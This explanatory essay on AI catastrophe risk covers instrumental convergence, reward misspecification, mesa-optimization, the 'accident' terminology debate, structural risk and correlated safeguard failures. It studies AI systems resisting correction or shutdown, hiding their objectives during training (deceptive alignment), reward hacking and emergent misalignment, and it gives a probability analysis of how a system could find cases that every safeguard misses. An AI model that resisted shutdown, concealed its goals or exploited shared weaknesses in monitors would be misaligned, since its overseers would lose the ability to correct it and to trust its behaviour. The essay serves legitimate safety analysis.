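Bostrom lists five things that would help an agent with almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping its present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so it can have a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself.

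A system has a similar reason to keep its goals, which is why it might resist correction. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until someone gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against everything it had cared about, so by its original goal, the change would be a disaster. The same is true if the original goal is a mistake and the change is its programmers' attempt to fix it.

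Some agents would make exceptions and change their own goals. An agent might adopt a new goal to make its promises credible, such as valuing revenge to deter others from harming it. Or it might delete part of a long list of goals to save storage space. These cases are fairly unusual, and none gives people a dependable way to correct a system.

Even a modest goal can lead an agent to acquire a lot of resources. Bostrom's example is an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has finished, it could check that all 32 meet the specification, then check again, and keep acquiring resources for further checks. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent carries on as long as checking has no relevant downside and no other action is more useful. So it matters a good deal whether designers penalize the agent for extra effort.

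The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that Bostrom's reasoning makes the wrong comparison. Bostrom needs to show that seeking *extreme* power serves a goal better than the alternatives, which include seeking a moderate amount or working directly on the task, and not just that power is useful. A robot whose goal is to win tonight's chess game would do better to study its opponent's openings than to break into a data centre. Trying to disempower humanity also has drawbacks, including the risk of failure.

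Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that a system far more capable than people would give up little by seeking power. They also distinguish closed-ended goals, such as having fun tonight, from open-ended goals, such as maximizing pleasure, which have no limits in time or space. Extreme amounts of power would help with many open-ended goals, and they expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems with such goals. A more direct way to reach a goal may not do much to prevent power-seeking either, because a system that can do many things at once could use the direct method and seek power as well.

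Their answer about the drawbacks of seizing power assumes that the system is already far superior to people. It does not apply to a system that people can still detect and stop, because an attempt by that system might well not be worthwhile. Sharadin's objection therefore suggests controlling such a system by keeping the drawbacks of an attempt large and its chance of success low.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also cite a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues that seeking power is optimal for most reward functions. "Most" refers to the range of possible reward functions, but developers do not pick theirs at random, and a trained system may not act optimally, so the result gives no probability that a real system will seek power.

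Bostrom himself limits the thesis. Acquiring resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that has no easy way to get them, or whose rivals have already taken them. Sienicki and Sienicki also treat the argument as conditional, because the value of resources or continued operation depends on the system and the constraints around it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find the argument credible but think establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence. They point to tests in which AI models tried to switch off oversight, though researchers disagree about how to interpret such incidents.

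### When does more optimization make things worse?

A small calculation illustrates the argument. Suppose the operators of an electricity grid have a budget of 10 units to split between delivering power at peak hours (*x*) and maintaining the lines (*y*), so *x* + *y* = 10. The true value is √*x* + √*y*, so both kinds of spending matter, and each extra unit of either adds less than the last. The AI system that divides the budget receives a reward only for √*x*.

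| Spending on power, *x* | Spending on maintenance, *y* | System's reward, √*x* | True value, √*x* + √*y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

If the system starts at *x* = 1, the true value rises with the reward until *x* reaches 5, so operators who had tried only weak systems might conclude that the reward worked well. After that, the reward keeps rising while the true value falls, and most of the fall comes at the end. Moving from 5 to 9 lowers the true value by 0.47, but moving from 9 to 10 lowers it by another 0.84, because the last unit of maintenance is worth far more than the tenth unit of power.

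The result assumes that the two kinds of spending compete for the same money, that the system can move all of it, and that nobody changes the reward along the way. It also depends on diminishing returns. If the true value were *x* + *y*, every division of the budget would be worth 10, and ignoring maintenance would do no harm.

The size of the budget is also fixed, although a more competent system might enlarge it. If the system doubled the budget to 20 and spent it all on power, the true value would be √20, or 4.47, the same as under the best division of the original 10. With a still larger budget, the people who depend on the grid would be better off even though the system spent nothing on maintenance. Competence at an incomplete goal can therefore be beneficial overall.

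The danger depends on how badly people need what the reward leaves out. With square roots, losing all maintenance reduces the value by only a limited amount. Suppose instead that the true value is ln *x* + ln *y*, where ln is the natural logarithm. An even split is then worth 3.22, but the value falls to −2.30 when *x* is 9.99 and *y* is 0.01, and it keeps falling without limit as *y* approaches zero. No increase in the budget can make up for losing *y* altogether. The logarithm is a better model of something like breathable air, and the optimizer framing is most worrying if rewards leave out such things.

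*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proved a general result of this type. Its model has a principal who cares about *L* attributes of the world and an agent whose reward covers a smaller number, *J*. The paper's supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), explains that people care about too many aspects of the world to list them all for a machine. More of any attribute is better for the principal but uses limited resources.

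Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give necessary and sufficient conditions under which endless optimization of *any* such incomplete reward drives the principal's utility arbitrarily low. The main condition is that, however low the principal sets the standard for "good enough", the states of the world that are both feasible and good enough form a compact set. Here that means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or unacceptable. The logarithmic example meets this condition, but the sum *x* + *y* fails it if the attributes can take any value, positive or negative, because a gain in one can always make up for a loss in the other.

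They also show that outcomes can improve if the reward refers to the full state of the world, for example by penalizing changes to attributes that nobody mentioned, or if the principal updates the reward over time. In the grid example, operators who looked at the lines when *x* reached 5 could have added maintenance to the reward. This would have solved the problem as long as they looked in time and the system accepted the change, so Wiener's point about speed and Omohundro's about resistance are central to the argument.

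The theorem assumes an agent that can keep optimizing without limit, and real systems fall well short of this. NeurIPS's *Consequences of Misaligned AI Meta Review* (2020) lists the result's applicability to real-world settings among the reviewers' concerns. Most reported reward hacking has also been benign, according to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, although it is unclear whether developers could easily avoid catastrophic cases. This record is reassuring about similar systems but is weaker evidence about more capable ones, because in the grid example nothing goes wrong until the system is good enough to push *x* past 5.

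### Specified objectives and learned objectives

In the grid example, the operators wrote the wrong reward and the system maximized it. A system can also have the wrong objective even when its developers wrote the right one. Evan Hubinger and colleagues made this distinction in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019).

Training is an optimization process. It searches through possible versions of a system for one that scores well on an objective the developers chose. Sometimes the search may find a system that does its own optimizing, by considering possible actions and choosing those that best serve an internal objective. Hubinger and colleagues call the developers' objective the *base objective*, such a system a *mesa-optimizer*, and its internal objective the *mesa-objective*. Training selects for good scores, and several different mesa-objectives might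 score equally well on the training data.

Natural selection is their main analogy. It favoured humans who left many descendants, but the humans it produced care about food, sex, status and much else, and many use contraception. In the environment where people evolved, pursuing these things usually led to descendants, so there was little selection pressure to want descendants for their own sake.

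Developers therefore face two separate tasks. *Outer alignment* means making the base objective match what they want, and *inner alignment* means making the system's own objective match the base objective. The peak-hours reward is a failure of outer alignment. The agent that ran to the coin's old location after researchers moved the coin is closer to a failure of inner alignment, because rewarding it for reaching the coin was reasonable. The example is imperfect, since the agent may have learned a simple habit without optimizing anything internally.

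Yudkowsky described a similar gap before these terms existed. In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed that machines learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that their values be based on this. Yudkowsky asked whether a system that had learned to tell smiles from frowns would also count a tiny drawing of a smiley face as a smile. While the system was weak, it could produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work. A much more powerful system might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard later revised the proposal so that people's expressions of agreement would teach the system to recognize happiness.

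The two failures need different fixes. Developers can correct a wrong base objective by rewriting it, but rewriting a sound one does not help when the learned objective is wrong. In that case they need training data on which the wrong objective would score badly, such as levels with the coin in different places, or some way to examine what the system has learned.

Examining behaviour might not be enough to detect a wrong objective, because a capable system might recognize that it was in training and perform well so that nobody would change it. Jha and colleagues describe this possibility, known as *deceptive alignment*, as an incentive for a system to hide its true objective until people can no longer interfere. It depends on more assumptions than the coin example does. The system needs a goal that extends beyond the current task, an understanding of its own situation and the ability to plan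 around both. If all of these hold, good test results could come from either a safe system or one that is hiding its objective.

### Are language models optimizers?

Most of these writers imagined an agent with a goal, such as a chess robot or a maker of paperclips. Today's best-known AI systems are language models, which begin by learning to predict text. In a blog post about whether models fail consistently, Anthropic objected that "LLMs are dynamical systems, not optimizers". LLMs are large language models, and a dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule. On this view, a model producing text follows a path through a huge space of possible states, and it has to be trained to act as an optimizer, which would probably take considerable effort.

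The research paper behind the post makes a related mathematical point. Systems that optimize a fixed objective have "measure zero" among all possible dynamical systems, which means roughly that a system picked at random would have no chance of being one.

A critical essay, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, rejects this as a reason for comfort. It includes a response from Anthropic's own model Claude Opus 4.5, which pointed out that the systems able to produce grammatical English also have measure zero, yet language models produce it routinely. Developers use training to find systems with the properties they want rather than picking systems at random, so a property's rarity among all possible systems is little evidence of how often training will produce it.

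The essay accepts that coherent optimization might take a lot of effort, but observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are already making that effort, because they want systems that can reliably solve extremely difficult problems over long periods. An agent that programs for a week has to keep track of its goal, recover from its errors and find ways around obstacles. Training that rewards these abilities teaches the model to pursue an objective effectively, whatever the model was like when it could only predict text.

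Even so, the model may not have one goal behind everything it does. One commenter on the essay, who considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, doubts that capable minds must serve a single grand purpose, since people take up new projects that have little to do with their old ones. A language model might similarly pursue each task well and keep nothing from one task to the next. It would then have less reason than Omohundro's chess robot to protect its goals over the long run. But it could still treat a safeguard as an obstacle during a long task, and it will have more opportunity to do so as developers assign longer tasks.

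## The dispute over calling an AI catastrophe an accident

If an AI agent treats a safeguard as an obstacle during a long task, gets past it and causes a disaster nobody wanted, that is an accident in ordinary English. Safety researchers have argued for years about whether to use that word. Some think it makes an unfamiliar danger easier to explain, while others think it misdescribes the danger or excuses the people who built the system.

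### The case for saying "AI accidents"

In *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms* (2017), Lee Sharkey urged the AI safety community to talk less about "AI risk" and more about "AI accidents". "AI risk" can mean any danger from AI, including misuse and mass unemployment. But safety organizations also used it specifically for a catastrophe caused by a powerful system with a badly designed objective. Someone who doubted such a catastrophe would happen might then say they weren't worried about AI risk, even if they worried about self-driving cars.

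Sharkey adopted the 2016 definition of an accident, which includes harm from a wrong objective, and so could place very different events on one scale with no upper limit. These events include a household robot that cooks the family's cat when told to cook something for dinner, justice-system software that learns to be racist, and the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms sent US share prices plunging. The most extreme example is a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

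If sceptics and worriers both talk about accidents, they disagree only about how large an accident can get, and both can support work on preventing the smaller ones. The word also makes clear to newcomers that nobody is being malicious. Sharkey thought that "AI risk" made people think of science fiction, and that they would find a catastrophe more believable if they reasoned towards it in small steps from events that had already happened. The term also helped officials, because few people in a hierarchical department want to be the one who raises superintelligence at a meeting, but a discussion of AI accidents includes the largest ones by default.

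Sharkey did not test these predictions about how audiences react. One reader reported getting funny looks when mentioning AI risks and promised to try the new term on fellow policy students. Another suggested testing both terms in a survey of AI researchers. A third cautioned that researchers might approve of preventing AI accidents while thinking only of cars. *Proposal*, an online essay from May 2023, revived the idea with an imaginary conversation in which the new wording raises a listener's chance of reading further from about 10 percent to about 30 percent, both invented figures.

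*Proposal* also makes the better argument that societies treat dangerous machinery more strictly than AI. A factory owner cannot satisfy a safety inspector with good intentions or one expert's brilliant plan. If people thought of a powerful AI system as heavy machinery, they might expect its developers to meet a similar standard.

### Harm from a system that works as specified

One reader of Sharkey's essay objected that an accident is a departure from a system's normal behaviour, whereas safety researchers worry about a system whose normal behaviour is destructive. They worry because a sufficiently advanced AI would do harm by thoroughly following any specification that people now know how to write. A commenter on *Proposal* similarly noted that "accident" implies a departure from a safe default, while many safety researchers think that harm is the default and that developers have to find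 one of the few ways to avoid it. Another commenter thought the situation would be more like a war, because somebody's mistake or greed might create the machine, but people would then face an opponent that plans.

Sharkey could answer that the 2016 definition of "accident" never required a malfunction. Some researchers still use the word this broadly. In October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki put "successful optimization as the source of failure" under the heading "Accidental Catastrophe". Others use it more narrowly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* treats accidents and misalignment as separate risks, alongside misuse and arms races.

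However, a wide definition does not determine what readers picture. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers, counts "failures of specification", meaning wrong objectives, as accidents. One of its fictional examples closely resembles the grid agent with the bad reward. During a heat wave, a utility's software keeps adjusting its power plants to exploit high prices without accounting for wear on the turbines. The company makes huge profits until the fifth week, when dozens of turbines fail and the power goes out.

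Yet the brief opens by calling machine learning "profoundly fragile" and giving this fragility as the reason advanced systems fail unpredictably. In the heat wave, the turbines gave out because the software did its job extremely well for a month, not because it was fragile. A policymaker who remembered only the opening would probably pay for sturdier software, so the objection has some force even against writers who define "accident" carefully.

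The choice of word could also affect who gets research money. Another of Sharkey's readers recalled that chemists had relabelled their work as nanotechnology in the 2000s, when nanotechnology attracted funding. Robots often crash into things, so much of ordinary robotics could count as preventing AI accidents. Students signing up for an AI safety course might not know whether to expect robot mishaps or runaway optimizers. This reader half-seriously proposed "Artificial Intelligence Motivation" as a name that fewer people could claim for their own work.

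Sharkey replied that many funders disliked research on very advanced AI, so a shared label was more likely to bring money to that research than to take it away. Neither of them had figures. The effect may depend on the funder. A foundation that already cares about powerful optimizers gains nothing from a vaguer word, but a government agency that would never fund "superintelligence" might fund a programme on accidents that included the same research.

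### Krueger: negligence is not an accident

Krueger's 2023 post objected for a different reason to dividing threats to humanity's survival into accidents and misuse. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly, as he thinks they do by default with any technology that can do great harm to outsiders, unless regulation prevents it. If a catastrophe followed, he argued, calling it an accident would make it sound unpredictable, although the developers should have known better and some almost certainly did. He considered "misuse" no more accurate, because it suggests a villain and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. But most people, in his view, are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to the world for a large personal benefit.

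Lawyers distinguish degrees of culpability between intentional harm and blameless accident. Krueger's post includes a slide on legal notions of culpability, and a comment below *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists five of them in a table that applies them to operators whose AI agent burns out a transmission line.

| Legal term | What the operators knew | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | They wanted the harm. | They want the line to burn out. |
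| Oblique intent | They knew it would follow from what they were doing. | They know the agent will destroy the line, but they want the power tonight. |
| Recklessness | They knew it might follow. | They know the agent might destroy the line and take the chance. |
| Negligence | They should have known it might follow. | They never ask whether the reward covers the equipment. |
| Accident | Nobody could have expected them to know. | A hidden flaw makes a new line fail under a normal load. |

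In this legal sense, only the last row is an accident. Krueger expects an AI catastrophe to fall in one of the middle rows, and people who divide all risks into accidents and misuse have no separate category for those rows.

Several researchers replied that engineers do not use "accident" in the legal sense. John Wentworth associated it with a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated". Steven Byrnes pointed out that President Jimmy Carter's inquiry into Three Mile Island had "accident" in its name but still assigned plenty of blame. He also gave the example of a driver who shuts his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and accidentally drives through the front door of an IKEA. "Accidentally" sounds natural there, even though nobody would think the driver innocent.

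Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, added that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. Shah thought Krueger's preferred word, "structural", sounded more forgiving because it implied that no particular person or organization had done wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but still worried that people who heard "accident" would think developers only needed to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

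Usage outside AI is also divided. Olivier Coutu noted that road safety specialists are giving up "accident" because it sounds like an excuse, like a child's after breaking a vase. Byrnes answered that the parents would probably tell the child to be more careful next time, accepting that the child hadn't meant to do it but still finding fault. System safety engineers mostly avoid the problem. As Kroll and colleagues explain, they use "accident" for an undesired outcome and "hazard" for the conditions that could lead to one, so calling the outcome an accident leaves open who created the hazard.

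Writers on AI also disagree about what counts as an accident. Arnold and Toner warn that some accidents happen because people dismiss known risks or fail to make obvious fixes. But Grey and Segerie define AI accidents as harm that occurs even though developers have good intentions and follow "reasonable safety practices", which is close to the meaning Krueger feared. They present the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, one of their examples, as a routine launch that went wrong because of a seal, and don't mention that engineers had raised concerns about cold weather. Krueger was therefore right that some people use "accident" in a way that hides negligence, even if Wentworth, Byrnes and Shah do not.

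The proposed replacements for "accident" also have problems. When one commenter suggested "recklessness", Rob Bensinger objected that researchers who didn't feel reckless would conclude that the warning was meant for somebody else. His main worry about "accident" was that it sounds minor, since people also use it for a broken plate.

### The Uber crash and the pressure behind it

Krueger's concern with incentives comes from what Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe called the *structural perspective* in a 2019 Lawfare article. They observed that people who think about misuse look for a malicious person to stop, and people who think about accidents look for an engineer who could have been more careful. Both look for one agent whose behaviour made the difference, but in many situations the danger would stay about the same if that agent behaved differently. After an avalanche, for example, it may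 be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than who set it off.

Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Because of its interlocking timetables, a country had to mobilize its army quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this helped turn a crisis into a general war, but others disagree. If the theory is right, the railways contributed to a disaster while working as designed, and nobody misused them.

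AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence. A country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack has less reason to strike first. If AI helped its rivals track its missiles and submarines, the country might fear losing its weapons and attack early in a crisis. AI would have made the war more likely even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

Structure also affects how people build AI, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated this with the fatal Uber crash of 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that brake off. They feared an overly sensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking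 of cutting the self-driving unit. More or better engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressure.

The official findings came nine months after the article and only partly fit it. The European Transport Safety Council's *"Inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash* (2019) confirms that the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving. But IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes a feature of Uber's own software, called "action suppression", that delayed any planned braking for one second while it alerted the human operator. Engineers had added it to prevent extreme manoeuvres after false alarms. That is a fairly ordinary engineering reason, since a car that brakes hard for nothing can also cause a crash. It makes competition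 look like a less complete explanation.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) decided that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. It listed as contributing causes Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, nevertheless called the crash "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by a company that had not made safety its top priority, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). Arizona prosecutors had already decided that Uber was not criminally liable.

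Shah and colleagues call a harm structural only if changing one person or system would not have prevented it. The Uber crash probably fails that test, because an attentive operator might have braked in time. But Uber's programme was likely to produce other crashes. If Uber had replaced that operator and changed nothing else, its cars would still have waited a second before braking, and the next operator, if bored, would still have had a phone to look at. The structural explanation therefore accounts better for how often such crashes happen than for why this one did.

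*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* avoids the problem by treating structure as a way of looking at any risk, not as a separate category. It describes the Uber crash as both an accident and a structural problem, because the crash involved some incompetence as well as bad incentives. The essay adds that asking what proportion of AI risk is structural therefore makes no sense. Krueger recommends the essay as a primer, but also writes that the large majority of the risk to humanity's survival is structural. His claim is easier to defend if it means that incentives are an important cause in most of the likely routes to catastrophe.

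### Harm without a single faulty system

*TASRA* (2023), a classification of risks to society by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, begins with harms that, unlike the Uber crash, nobody can trace to a particular machine. Critch and Russell sort risks by accountability, asking whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people act as one, and whether they act deliberately. They borrow their method from fault trees, which engineers use to divide possible failures into branches so that they do not miss any.

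Their first category is *diffusion of responsibility*, and their real-world example is the 2010 Flash Crash. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, though people reversed the damage. Sharkey counts the same event as an accident, and it was one in the sense that nobody intended it. But testing each company's algorithm alone might have revealed nothing to repair.

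Critch and Russell also tell a story about an algorithm that predicts whether a person is likely to be arrested. Employers use it to screen applicants, so innocent people who resemble past offenders struggle to find work, and some start stealing to meet basic needs. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate. The algorithm receives data on the resulting arrests and then rates those people as even more likely to be arrested. Its predictions could be accurate at every stage and still help cause the crime they predict.

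A longer story, the *Production Web*, is about a whole economy. Companies adopt software that does managers' work, and those that insist on keeping people fall behind. The automated companies prefer to trade with each other because they all work faster that way. Eventually mining, construction, freight and manufacturing companies form a loop that can run without people. The loop uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, but by then people depend on it too heavily to stop it easily. At best they shut it down and face decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. At worst they go to war with the automated companies, or die out before they can organize a defence.

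The stories are fiction, and the Flash Crash did far less lasting harm than the Production Web does. Bad objectives also play some part in the Production Web. Its companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status that their software learned by imitating human executives, and Critch and Russell describe these objectives as misaligned with humanity's long-term survival. Someone who favours the optimizer framing could reasonably claim the story as an example. But people would have to prevent it differently from the paperclip machine. A company that made its own software more cautious would lose business to its rivals, and the loop would form without it. Critch and Russell therefore propose that regulators watch how algorithms interact across the whole economy, somewhat as the US Food and Drug Administration protects people from small amounts of lead that no single diner would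 notice.

Another of their categories, *wilful indifference*, comes closest to what Krueger had in mind. In the story illustrating it, a company's automated testing system learns to win users by making them cause problems for each other that only the company's products can solve. Some employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changes to a profitable strategy. It didn't set out to hurt anyone, but after the complaints it could foresee the harm.

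### Connotations and causes

Byrnes suggested a thought experiment to test how much of the dispute is about words. A browser extension replaces "accident" everywhere with a long phrase meaning an incident that the people who ran the AI did not specifically intend or want. If a complaint disappears after the replacement, it was about the word's connotations.

Using the longer phrase does avoid the complaint that "accident" excuses developers, because it leaves the question of fault open. But a writer can also keep "accident" without excusing developers by naming the people who ignored a warning. The NTSB called its report on the Uber crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a "Highway Accident Report" and still criticized the company in it. Sharkey's hopes for the word and Bensinger's worry that it sounds minor are also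 about connotation, and a survey could measure how listeners respond.

Krueger said he would dislike the extension too, partly because it still implies a single piece of AI code and a group of people who run it, which leaves out many of the ways a catastrophe could happen. Byrnes then gave his own example, in which two countries each use AI to help win a war and everyone dies in the crossfire. He would call this neither an accident nor misuse, and he agreed with Krueger that the two categories do not cover everything.

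They continued to disagree about what to do. Byrnes wants researchers to work out a technical plan, a sort of manual, for building very advanced AI without a catastrophe nobody wanted. Krueger considers the manual incredibly ambitious and doubts that it can be separated from the problem of getting everyone to follow it. He thinks it would be significantly easier for people to agree never to build such systems than to agree to wait until they can do so safely. Byrnes doubts that anyone could permanently prevent such systems from being built, and if he is right, people will eventually need the manual.

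In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) study Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX. They argue that the organizations building AI face the same pressures that helped cause those disasters, however capable the systems become. Byrnes and Shah had used two of the same events to show that people can be to blame for an accident. The two arguments are compatible, because a company can deserve blame for giving in to a pressure that its competitors also face. But if the pressure is the main cause, punishing one company will do little to prevent the next disaster.

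The objection that a dangerous optimizer works as specified also still applies under the new wording. Nobody intends the robot to cook the cat or the machine to turn the world into paperclips, so both still belong on Sharkey's scale. The remaining dispute is whether the methods that prevent harm at the lower end of the scale would also work at the upper end, where the system may cause harm because it is so good at its task.

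## Where the two framings predict different things

Methods that prevent small disasters should also help prevent large ones if both come from the same kinds of error, as the accident framing holds. If large disasters instead come from a system that is good at the wrong task, as the optimizer framing holds, those methods may stop working as the potential harm grows. Nobody can test this by causing a catastrophe, but the premises of the two framings also imply different things about present systems.

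| | Accident framing | Optimizer framing |
|---|---|---|
| **Systems become more competent** | Harm per task falls. | Harm may fall at first, but rises once systems can exploit what the objective leaves out. |
| **People give clearer instructions** | The behaviour stops, if confusion caused it. | The behaviour stops where the instruction applies and returns in other forms elsewhere. |
| **Small failures occur** | They resemble large ones, so counting them gives fair warning. | They may reveal a bad objective, but a clean record is weak evidence about a more capable system. |
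| **Several safeguards work together** | They fail independently unless they share a part or a cause. | They fail together, because the system finds cases that all of them miss. |

Few people would accept everything in either column. For instance, Perrow wrote about accidents, not optimizers, but he expected safeguards to interact badly.

### Competence and harm

In the earlier budget example, the true value rose until the system was spending half the grid's budget on power, then fell. Both framings are therefore consistent with a period in which better systems do less harm, and only a later rise in harm would distinguish them.

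Total harm is a poor measure for this purpose because people give better systems more to do. If an agent's rate of harmful errors drops from one in 1,000 tasks to one in 10,000, and its owners respond by using it 20 times as often, the number of accidents doubles even though each task is ten times safer.

Sienicki and Sienicki likewise reject the rule that more capable AI means greater danger. They argue that the danger also depends on a system's autonomy, access and safeguards. A fair test would give systems of different competence the same tasks, objective and permissions, and then sort the harm by cause. The accident framing would gain support if every kind of harm fell as competence rose, and the optimizer framing would gain support if slips became rarer while reward hacking became more common. It would also help to know whether a system makes the same mistake on every attempt.

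Some recent evidence favours the accident framing here. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). If competence alone led to more cheating, the newest models should cheat more. But new models usually differ from old ones in training as well as ability, and developers who had seen earlier models cheat had good reason to train against it. The improvement could come from a better objective, which would be consistent with both framings.

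### Clearer instructions

Clearer instructions help a system that lacked information about what people wanted, but they do little for the grid agent without the maintenance record, because that agent can't follow an order to protect weak lines if it has no data on which lines are weak. So some accidents will continue however clearly people write their instructions.

An instruction can also correct a bad objective. Language models take much of their objective from the prompt, so telling a model never to sacrifice equipment for output changes its task. If the behaviour then stops, either framing can explain the change. The result is more informative if the behaviour continues in a model that demonstrably understood the instruction.

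A formal argument supports expecting this in the case of shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its off button. Given six assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects from staying on will reliably try to prevent the press. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has tampered with the button.

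Thorstad compares this to a dog that picks up something foul on a walk. The dog would rather eat it but drops it when asked. Similarly, a model trained to follow instructions might prefer to keep running only until someone asks it to stop. At least one of the six assumptions would then be false for that model.

Researchers could learn more by giving a model one general statement of its priorities and then placing it in situations the statement does not mention. The statement should help in almost all of them if the model had only been unsure of its priorities, but if the model works around anything not explicitly forbidden, people will have to keep adding prohibitions.

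### Small failures as warnings

James Reason wanted hospitals to collect near misses because the weaknesses behind them could later kill someone. If AI failures are similar, a developer can learn about rare disasters from common mishaps. Yudkowsky's hypothetical smile-making machine would give developers no early mishaps to learn from, because it behaves well until it becomes powerful. A capable model might also behave well during a test because it recognizes that it is being tested.

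People who favour the optimizer framing still take small failures seriously. The title of Cawley's article quotes a warning that cheating on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems where the stakes are higher. But people who favour this framing are less reassured when small failures are absent.

Researchers can test whether one kind of small failure leads to others. Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models on the narrow task of writing insecure code and found that the models then misbehaved in many unrelated areas, a result called *emergent misalignment*. MacDiarmid and colleagues later found that reward hacking during training could have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeats that work with openly available models. The models consistently learned to hack their rewards. They then misbehaved egregiously on some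 tests, but not at high or consistent rates across all of them.

A developer who finds reward hacking has a reason to look for worse behavior, but can't tell from the hacking alone how bad that behavior will be. Ordinary accidents can also be hard to foresee. At Three Mile Island, no one had learned from the earlier failures what they would do in combination.

A longer study could record the minor failures of one generation of models and check how well they predict the serious failures of the next. If serious failures of a new kind came from models with clean records, that would favour the optimizer framing.

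### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose a developer has three safeguards, each of which misses one dangerous case in ten. If they fail independently, all three miss a case with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Now suppose that 5 percent of dangerous cases defeat all three at once, and that the safeguards fail independently on the other 95 percent. The share that gets through is

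0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095,

or about 5.1 percent. That is 51 times as many as before, and the usual ways of strengthening the defences hardly help.

| Safeguards | Share that gets through if all failures are independent | Share that gets through if 5% of cases defeat every safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Three, each missing 1 case in 10 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| Four, each missing 1 case in 10 | 0.01% | 5.0% |
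| Three, each missing 1 case in 100 | 0.0001% | 5.0% |

In the last column, the miss rates apply to the 95 percent of cases without the shared weakness. Across all cases, each safeguard in the first row misses 14.5 percent. If each missed exactly 10 percent of all cases, including the shared 5 percent, about 5.0 percent would still get through.

A developer can check for this problem by counting how many of the cases that one safeguard missed were also missed by a second. The second would miss one in ten of those cases if the safeguards were independent, but it misses about four in ten in the example with a shared weakness.

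Repeated attempts make the difference more serious. If a system makes 20 random attempts, the chance that at least one gets past all three safeguards is about 2 percent when the safeguards are independent and 65 percent when they share the weakness. A system that can work out which cases all three miss does not need 20 attempts. The accident framing can include shared causes, such as a power cut that silences every alarm, but a power cut is not deliberately timed for when the alarms are weakest.

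Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven real alignment techniques with seven conditions that could defeat them, to see how much the techniques' failures might overlap. They note that ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail only once in ten billion if their failures were independent, but if they always failed in the same conditions, all ten would offer no more protection than one.

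Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. In the first, people rate a model's outputs; in the second, an AI system rates them according to written principles; and in the third, called *weak-to-strong generalization*, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that five conditions could make all three fail: very large or sudden gains in capability, deceptive alignment that appears early in training, emergent misalignment, tasks that are about as hard to check as to do, and alignment training that generalizes dangerously to new situations. The two that use AI supervision could also fail if AI systems collude.

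They see more promise in combining two other techniques. In *AI debate*, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, which could expose a model that only pretends to be aligned. In *representation engineering*, researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Representation engineering might not catch a model that learned early to deceive, but it avoids most of the weaknesses they find in debate. Both techniques could still fail if a model generalizes in dangerous ways.

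The one technique they consider free of that last problem is *Scientist AI*, a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. Its drawback is a high "safety tax", which is what a developer gives up to make a system safe, usually performance. A company that fears falling behind its competitors may refuse to accept that loss.

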